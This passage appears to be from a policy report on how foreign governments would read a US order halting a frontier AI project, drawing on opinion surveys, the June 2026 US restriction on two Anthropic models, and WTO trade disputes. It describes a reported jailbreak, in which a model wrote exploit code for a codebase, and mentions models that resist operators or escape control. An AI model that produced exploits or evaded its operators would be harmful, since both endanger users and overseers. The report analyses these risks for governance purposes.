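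Analysts quoted in *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, said that India is not yet pushing the AI frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, quotes the view that competition makes a slowdown impossible, and that if the United States stops, "then maybe China will go ahead". A host state that reasoned this way might shelter a halted project even if it feared the model.

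In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspected that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk might have self-serving reasons for wanting a slowdown, but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A host state would also need to judge whether a warning is true separately from the motives of the person giving it.

None of these writers speaks for the Indian government. MK complained in mid-September that the government had set up AI forums and missions and issued declarations, but had not publicly argued that some technical progress might need to slow down. If that is right, Indian ministers had taken much the same position as the Chinese foreign ministry, which called for safeguards without endorsing a halt.

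### A survey experiment in seven countries

Opinion surveys also give evidence of how much weight people in these countries give to safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country had at least 2,000 respondents, drawn from online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

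The study used a conjoint design, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The results below show how much more often people chose a proposal when it had the first feature in the column heading instead of the second.

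| Country | Safety over innovation (percentage points) | International over national rules (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 |

The preference for safety was about a quarter as strong in India as in the whole sample, and about a tenth as strong in China. Both estimates were statistically significant without weights, but fell just short of significance when Lundgren and Tallberg weighted the samples to match each population. The Indian estimate is less certain than the Chinese one because people with little education made up only about 5% of the Indian sample, so each of them was weighted heavily, and because 53% of Indian respondents failed an attention check.

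Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth because both countries have large AI sectors and are at earlier stages of economic development. South Africa has no leading laboratory either, yet its respondents preferred safety more strongly than the whole sample, so a weak preference for safety is not common to all countries without one. Indian respondents also favoured international rules by 5.4 points. An order from one foreign government would not satisfy that preference, but one agreed by many countries might.

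The researchers defined elite respondents as people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. The 1,632 elite respondents preferred safety less strongly than 6,446 people with none of these characteristics, by 8.5 points. The elite group's preference for government over company rule-making was 8.6 points stronger.

The 8.5-point gap may partly reflect nationality rather than status, so it is weak evidence that ministers, who are usually educated and well paid, care less about safety than their citizens do. The comparison was not planned in advance, and it pooled all seven countries. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes by national standards, compared with 13% in Germany. The elite group therefore probably included many people from India and China, where the preference for safety was weakest.

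Even a perfect estimate of well-paid professionals' views would be weak evidence of how the few people who decide whether to shelter a project would act. A defence minister has secret briefings, a party to satisfy and a relationship with Washington to protect. The experiment did not cover models that escape human control, foreign halt orders or distrust of another government's motives. It also took place before the incidents and disputes of 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety, so those events may have changed opinion.

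Asking officials directly would be more informative. Researchers have done this on other subjects, for example in a 2018 experiment on costly signals with members of Israel's parliament.

### Why states without laboratories might fear advanced AI

Several African scholars see catastrophic risk from AI as a concern for countries without leading laboratories too. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help determine whether the world suffers a catastrophe from AI that is more capable than the best humans and pursues aims its developers did not intend. They point out that a developer could train such a system on a supercomputer or in a data center in one of these countries, where workers already supply much of the human feedback that companies use in training. Local engineers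 could also adapt a powerful model that a foreign company had released for anyone to download.

The first of these possibilities is close to that of a halted project moving abroad. Once a defector asks to use a developing country's data centers, that country's government has to decide whether the training run goes ahead, so the country is no longer just a consumer of AI, as developing countries are usually described.

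Abungu and colleagues want governments to require developers of adapted models to assess the risks, report them to a public agency, and get approval before release if the assessment shows severe risk or great uncertainty. They admit that such rules need capable public bodies, which many of these countries lack. But they think India and Singapore have shown, for instance in collecting taxes, that they can build effective agencies when a goal matters enough to them.

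Abungu and colleagues also draw a warning from climate policy. Several developing countries argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and India, the world's third-largest carbon emitter, became a central figure in the negotiations before the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if the same countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. A coalition of such countries could resist international limits on AI, and it would see a halt order as a limit on growth.

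Abungu and colleagues assume that the danger is plausible and show that these states could influence it, but influence alone does not give a government a reason to be cautious. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) appeal more directly to self-interest in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, arguing that countries with fewer resources would find it harder to absorb the shocks that advanced AI might cause. In 2022 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual output. More capable AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe.

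They also put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10% of their gross domestic product. Those two figures cannot both be right, since the continent's output is measured in trillions of dollars. The Costa Rican case alone shows that an attack by people with ordinary tools can badly harm a small state, but it is less useful as evidence about loss of control.

Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in the argument that safety is a luxury good, which a poor government can reasonably postpone until it has dealt with hunger and power cuts. But they reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived. They also argue that the choice between safety and growth is largely artificial, and that large technology firms help make it seem real by influencing what governments prioritise. The reply works well for harms that are already visible, but a finance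 minister could still say that preventing a speculative catastrophe is a job for the countries building the systems that might cause it.

Governments in the global south are also doing some safety work. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and has set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new AI applications under supervision. Thigo called Kenya the network's only member from the global south, but Singapore is also a member, and Abungu and colleagues count it as part of the global south. India has supported the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

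However, the Indian-backed network's main projects concern multilingual testing, harm to women, government purchasing, evaluation methods and health information systems. These are sensible priorities. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said at the launch event that a phrase meaning a pregnant woman's waters have broken can translate literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might miss an emergency. But none of the projects focuses on models that evade human control, so a government can support AI safety research for years and still have no experts who could assess the reason for a halt order.

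Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks. The latter arise when institutions use AI badly or in places it was never tested for. She calls fears about frontier models legitimate but wants safety bodies to study ordinary harms too, and suggests a regional institute under the African Union. If that institute could also test frontier models, African governments would no longer depend entirely on evidence from the state ordering a halt.

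### Doubt, priorities and distrust

When a minister answers a question about AI danger by talking about access, the government may not believe in the danger, may believe in it but rank it below development, or may take it seriously but distrust the governments and companies that invoke it. Foreign observers may assume the first. These attitudes would lead to different readings of the same halt order, as the illustrative model from earlier shows. In each case below, penalties from other states are 5 and the loss from a dangerous project is 100.

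| Attitude | Assumptions before the order | Probability of danger after the order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the danger | Danger 1%, trust 0.9, benefit 20 | 5.6% | Shelters, because the threshold is 15% |
| Ranks the danger below development | Danger 5%, trust 0.9, benefit 40 | 23.5% | Shelters, because the threshold is 35% |
| Accepts the danger but distrusts those who invoke it | Danger 30%, trust 0.3, benefit 20 | 42% | Refuses, because the threshold is 15% |

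A government that doubts the danger would read the order as a mistake or a pretext. In this example, its trust in the issuing state starts high, at 0.9, and falls to about 0.71 because it sees no good reason for the order. Its diplomats may remain friendly, but proof of the issuing state's sincerity would hardly persuade them.

A government that puts development first could believe the order's claims and still object to it. It thinks the project would bring jobs, computing power and independence from foreign suppliers, and it accepts a risk that a richer country would refuse. If the benefit were 20 instead of 40, the same government would reject the project. Its reading of the order is the least suspicious of the three, and the dispute is about who bears the losses from stopping.

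The distrustful government would probably be the most hostile in public. It might call the order self-serving, as Samrat X and Sharma suspected the slowdown call might be, and demand to know why it had no say. But it would not want the model on its territory, because it already thought the project might well be dangerous. An issuing state that judged only by public statements could mistake this government for a likely host and overlook the friendly government that doubts the danger.

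These types are simplified. Distrust does not always lead a host to refuse shelter, since the distrustful host in the earlier example started at 5% and sheltered the project. Within one government, a science adviser may also worry about loss of control while a finance minister worries about growth.

The public record rarely shows which attitude a government holds. Singh's remarks in New Delhi could reflect a government that puts development first or one that takes the danger seriously. Thigo's emphasis on power suggests distrust, but he did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was. In his remark about slumber, Abiy ranked two worries without saying how serious he thought either was. Asking a government privately would reveal more, for example whether it would still want the project if its own engineers found that the model resisted instructions. A government that put development first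 might still say yes, while one that merely distrusted Washington would probably say no.

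## The June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models on national security grounds, then withdrew the order 18 days later. The order restricted the use of finished models but did not stop the company from developing new ones, so it was not a halt order. Even so, it is probably the best evidence so far of how foreign governments react when the US government restricts a frontier model and keeps most of its reasons private.

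### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered the technology so disruptive that it gave access to only a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

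At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic said the directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any of them access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

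Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Quartz (2026) put the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

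### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on export control law, which allows the government to require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. This was the first known US use of that law against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence.

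The letter became public on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a clause in a 2018 statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation was an odd choice, because Lutnick restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

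It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities from its answers, which Anthropic itself has complained about. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, but also noted that the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill in January extending export law to remote access.

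A foreign official could interpret this weak legal basis in two ways. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so a sincerely alarmed government would have had to stretch an existing statute. But the tool Lutnick chose also let him act without persuading anyone else. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Their formal agreement would have given foreign governments at least some evidence that the concern went beyond one office.

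### What each side said about the danger

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein summarises the fullest public version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

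In his letter, Lutnick emphasised a different part of the risk, possible exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

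Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported the company's own tests. In one case described in the Amazon report, Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 denied them very little, at least for this technique.

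The company objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. In its statement, it still supported a government right to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay published the day before the order.

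Anthropic's tests have an obvious weakness as evidence because the company had a strong incentive to find the problem trivial. They also don't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to do something worse. The dispute over whether Anthropic refused to act may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic said it had never received a disclosure of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. If it thought the report was harmless, it could have given an answer that officials took as a refusal.

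Kessler said that assessing models was the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Awkwardly for the government, Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A foreign ministry that read both statements would want to know what CAISI had told Lutnick before 12 June.

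### The terms of withdrawal

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

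In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick said that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", presumably the risk of the model reaching people it was not meant for, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. When the last controls ended, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied the department. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticises the whole settlement for a similar lack of clarity, because the two sides reached it through private letters and published no standard for imposing or lifting such an order.

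The US government lifted the restriction after Anthropic had blocked a particular jailbreak and made commitments to the government. We would expect this if the government had feared the jailbreak, but also if it had wanted more influence over the company. The commitments all concerned security, which somewhat favours the first explanation, but a sceptic could still argue that the government used the restriction to obtain the promise of early access and computing power.

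### India's request for assurances

India raised the matter with American officials in Washington, alongside a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. Its delegation was worried about the "kill switch", the American ability to turn off a model that other countries relied on. On 25 June, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, told Seth (2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*) that there was an understanding with the Americans that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance."

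Krishnan said the American concern was "fundamentally how these models could potentially be used", and that officials were considering a way to review models before release. He described the motive much as a friendly American official might have, and did not accuse Washington of protecting its companies. India asked for a promise about supply, which it would have needed whether or not the jailbreak was serious.

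The promise may not be worth much. The account of it comes from the side that received it, and Krishnan's own wording was tentative. The next day, in the letter that let Mythos 5 return, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The promise also covers only access already provided, so Washington could still withhold the next model from the start.

A lasting promise of this kind would also make a sincere order harder to issue. If American officials later discovered that a model in use in India was dangerous, they would have to leave it running there or break the promise. If they broke it, Indian officials could treat that as evidence of bad faith even if the danger was real.

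Indian commentators were less restrained than Krishnan. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) described the order as geopolitical experts' worst fear coming true and argued for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country controls itself.

### European and Canadian reactions

The European Commission accepted that the models posed a danger but objected to the US order. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 14 June that the new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns that need to be addressed", but that contingency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI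 after US blocks Anthropic models*). She also said that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (China Daily, 2026).

Virkkunen's first remark comes close to disputing the motive, since it implies that a security measure aimed at Europeans had the wrong target. But she did not say that Washington had invented the hazard. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the Commission then negotiated with the White House for access. The order had cut off NATO and denied access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had either just received it or was about to.

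Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to the same report. British officials had more evidence about the model than most governments, because Anthropic lists Britain's AI Security Institute among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The request suggests that British officials were comfortable having the model in Britain, but they may not have thought it harmless, since a government that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks would have wanted the best model for its own defence.

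Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was the most explicit about motive. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He added that the mistake would be to accept the situation without diversifying. Canada was then in a trade war with the United States, so Carney had a ready audience for an accusation of protectionism, but he chose not to make one. He also had a policy to promote, a $2.3 billion AI strategy launched ten days earlier that treated reliance on foreign cloud providers as a weakness, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

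Outside government, Europeans disagreed about what the order meant. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thought it might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but in *The Anthropic episode* he rejected the idea of a deliberate kill switch against allies. Researchers surveyed in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* called it a wake-up call. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

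### China's reaction

The published transcripts of the Chinese foreign ministry's first briefings after the order, on 15 and 16 June, do not mention it (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 15, 2026*, 2026; China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 16, 2026*, 2026). On 17 June Lin accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", but he was answering a question about the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign companies, not the order (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026*, 2026). The measures Beijing took against American companies on 22 June were also a response to something else, a US list of "Chinese military companies", according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026).

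One likely reason for the quiet is that China lost little. Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services the year before. As Gordon (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Chinese AI companies even stood to gain, because foreign customers who could no longer count on American models might turn to cheaper Chinese ones that anyone can download.

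Chinese officials seem to have taken the model's power seriously. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* cites a Bloomberg report that they were increasingly worried someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China, and that they questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They feared what Americans might do with the model, so an order reserving it for Americans would not have reassured them.

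Commentators made the accusations. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a column in the state-run China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics and called export controls on AI "naive and futile". In August a state-linked social media account described the "control" that Washington wanted over AI as an attempt to make China accept an international order partly defined by American companies. The post was about American AI policy in general, but it shows how easily commentators could present the June order as part of an effort to contain China.

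The table covers officials only.

| Government | Danger | American motive | Procedure | Own dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not disputed | Described as concern about how people might use the models | Wanted access to continue once given | Raised the "kill switch" with US officials |
| European Commission | Accepted "serious cybersecurity concerns" | Not disputed directly; denied that Europe was a risk | Objected to discrimination against partners | Called for technological sovereignty |
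| Britain | Not disputed in its reported request | Not disputed in its reported request | Asked for an exemption | Implied by the request |
| Canada | Not disputed | "Nobody has done anything wrong" | Not disputed | Warned of overreliance on a few American models |
| China | Reportedly feared Mythos as a weapon | Complained of US export controls in another case | Not raised at the first two briefings | Reportedly questioned the denial of access |

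None of these officials called the danger imaginary, but that offers only limited reassurance to a state issuing a future order. Cyberattacks are familiar, so a minister could accept this warning without believing that an AI system might escape its operators. Allies who wanted the models back also had good reason to be polite to the government that controlled access to them.

### Features that invited suspicion

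A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, so a ban based on nationality did not match the hazard that Sacks described. It fitted Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence better, but that concern could hardly justify including Canadian or British citizens. The nationality test is partly defensible because export control law applies to transfers to foreigners and gives the Commerce Department no means of stopping Americans from using an American product. The test may therefore reflect the limits of that law rather than a wish to favour Americans. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, classes the order as "certainly harmful", but this describes its effect on trade, not its motive.

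The test also made the order harder for outsiders to check. Its terms shut out foreign governments as well as foreign customers, which stopped bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute from trying the reported technique on the models. A state that wants other states to believe its warning would do better to give their engineers more access while the restriction lasts.

Little evidence came out by other means. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem first. A host state would want much the same answers, and if American legislators did not have them six days after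 the order, foreign ministries probably did not either.

Because the US government published no reasons for the order, rival explanations spread. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists three: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, that the administration was escalating its dispute with the company over military uses of AI, and that researchers had jailbroken the model. The first would be a worry about proliferation, the second a political vendetta, and the third a safety concern. An official in Seoul or Brussels could not tell from the order which explanation was true, or whether all three were.

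The dispute with the Pentagon made the second explanation hard to dismiss. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from his department, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, according to Rozenshtein. Later in June, President Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit in France and afterwards said he no longer viewed Anthropic as a national security threat. A foreign observer could reasonably ask why the response to a flaw in a model's safeguards should depend on the president's opinion of the model's developer.

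Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The sudden change suggests either an emergency or a government without a settled policy. Anthropic's foreign users had no warning, though the company had some if Sacks was right that officials first asked it to act.

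### Features that suggested sincerity

The order would have been a very poor way to win markets for American AI. Commercial protectionism normally helps domestic companies, but this order hurt Anthropic, one of America's leading AI companies. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) puts the company's value at $965 billion. American customers also lost access to the models, and CEPA, a Washington policy institute, concluded that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

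The order's strength as a costly signal depends on who bore the cost. Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use the models, so American customers lost out because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. Anthropic's own loss is weaker evidence of the government's sincerity than a similar loss to a firm on good terms with the administration would be, because officials who disliked Anthropic may not have minded it. As in the earlier illustration, a distrustful host's decision could depend on how often it thought insincere governments would issue such an order. Hosts could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same expensive order, depending on whether they saw Anthropic as a national champion or as the president's enemy.

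The treatment of OpenAI is probably better evidence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and the company released it to only a small group of approved customers. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company's models, or at least had begun to act as if they were. But the government only made a request of OpenAI, before launch, rather than issuing a legal order after launch as it had with Anthropic. It also made that request only after critics had asked why Anthropic was the only company facing restrictions.

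The warning came from Amazon, which also suggests that the order was sincere. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose from a false alarm. Anthropic had also done more than anyone to persuade governments that the technology was dangerous. Ars Technica summarises a Financial Times analysis which found that words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026, against 0.6 for OpenAI. An official who read those warnings could have issued the order in good faith, even if this jailbreak was minor.

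Given these features, the government, which was already hostile to Anthropic, probably acted on a real but poorly documented security concern more harshly than it might have with another company. The evidence that would settle this is still unpublished.

### How far the comparison goes

The foreign reactions came from customers who had lost a product. An order to stop an unfinished training run would take nothing away from hospitals in Delhi or NATO's cyber defenders on the day it was issued, so it would cause less immediate anger about dependence. But a foreign government that had never used the model could not check the claimed danger against its own experience.

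The June order affected development in one way, because for two weeks Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the two models. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. But nobody told the company to stop training new models, and officials said they feared misuse by people, which a better filter on users' requests could reduce. Such a filter would not fix a model that might resist its operators.

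The restriction also lasted only 18 days, which gave governments little time to move beyond first reactions. Most of them could wait that long, whereas an indefinite restriction might have pushed them to retaliate or offer shelter. Anthropic complied at once, called the order a misunderstanding and asked no other state for shelter, so even Austria never had to decide whether to accept a project against the US government's wishes.

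A team that tried to take a half-trained model abroad would face a stronger legal case than Anthropic did. The main legal doubt in June was whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Rozenshtein thinks export control law applies most clearly to model weights, which the team would be taking with them. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

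## How earlier safety restrictions were judged by the states they affected

Older safety restrictions have left a fuller public record than the June order has. In two trade disputes, judges had to decide whether a government's health measure was protectionist. Two treaties, on the ozone layer and on nuclear weapons, drew objections from governments that at first refused to join. India objected to both, and it eventually joined the ozone treaty but still rejects the nuclear one.

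### The European ban on hormone-treated beef

During the 1980s the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, banned farmers from using hormones to fatten cattle and banned imports of meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada, where the practice was legal and common, complained to the WTO in 1996 and won before a panel the next year. The appeal ruling, the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), also went against the EC, but on narrower grounds.

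The judges applied the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. It allows a government to protect its people more strictly than international standards recommend, as long as it bases its measures on a risk assessment. For substances in food, a risk assessment means evaluating their potential to harm health.

The judges interpreted the requirement generously. A government need not show that harm is probable, because "potential" refers to what is possible, and the risk need not reach a minimum size. The government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation. It may also act in good faith on the opinion of a minority of qualified scientists, which the judges thought especially defensible when a threat to life seems imminent. But it cannot rely only on science's inability to prove anything completely safe, and the results of the assessment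 must "reasonably support" the measure.

The EC failed even this test. Most of the studies it submitted had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. It also cited work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer that showed a general cancer risk from hormones of this kind, but that work did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle, the danger the EC had given as its reason for the ban. One scientist advising the panel thought there was a small risk, which the panel described as between zero and one in a million. He had not studied the residues, so the judges did not let his opinion outweigh the studies that had examined them.

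The EC had a better argument, that farmers might misuse the hormones and inspectors might fail to notice, but it did not do the research to support it. The panel had refused to treat such misuse as part of a risk assessment. The appeal judges disagreed, because they said an assessment should cover danger "in the real world where people live and work and die". However, only one study before them analysed the problem systematically, and it offered a theoretical framework without investigating any actual abuse.

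For one of the six hormones, melengestrol acetate, the judges had almost no evidence. The United States and Canada had declined to submit their own assessments, calling them proprietary and confidential. The EC lost on that hormone too. A government that halts an AI project could have the same difficulty if the laboratory owns the most relevant test results.

The panel had also found that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. It compared the hormones with carbadox, a known carcinogen that farmers mixed into piglets' feed. The EC tolerated unlimited residues of carbadox in pork but none of the added hormones in beef. The panel noted that the EC had a surplus of beef but not of pork, and cared more about competing abroad in pork. It inferred that the EC wanted to keep American and Canadian beef out.

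The appeal judges agreed that the EC had no good reason to treat carbadox and the hormones so differently, but they reversed the finding of disguised restriction. They considered an unjustified inconsistency a "warning signal" of protectionism that needed other evidence to confirm it. The record of the EC's rulemaking instead showed public anxiety about cancer, scandals over a black market in veterinary drugs, and a wish to replace conflicting national laws with a single rule. The ban also applied to European farmers.

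The EC's ban was thus sincere but unsupported. It resembles a sincere but mistaken halt order, although the judges never decided that the meat was harmless. They could recognise the EC's sincerity partly because Europeans had argued about hormones in public for years. A halt order that a minister signs at short notice would leave much less evidence of sincerity.

The finding cleared the EC of protectionism, but it did not make the ban acceptable to the countries that lost sales. The EC kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada retaliated with tariffs. The WTO Appellate Body was still dealing with the retaliation nine years later, in *United States* (2008).

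### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the EC was challenging a restriction this time. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn casings with new tread. These tyres have a short life, so they add to the heaps of waste tyres where disease-carrying mosquitoes breed and fires break out. European manufacturers wanted to keep selling them in Brazil. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health, and the EC did not dispute on appeal that Brazil had adopted it for that purpose.

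Brazil lost because of its exemptions. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on trade in goods, lets a state restrict trade for purposes that include protecting human life and health. The article's opening paragraph, called the chapeau, adds two limits. The state must not use such a measure to restrict trade in disguise, and must not apply it so that similarly placed countries suffer "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". A measure with a good purpose can therefore still fail if the government applies it unfairly.

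One of Brazil's exemptions was for retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after Uruguay challenged the ban before a Mercosur tribunal and won. The other came from Brazilian courts, which had ordered officials to let domestic companies import used casings. A worn European casing could therefore enter Brazil if a Brazilian company was going to retread it, but not if a European company had already retreaded it.

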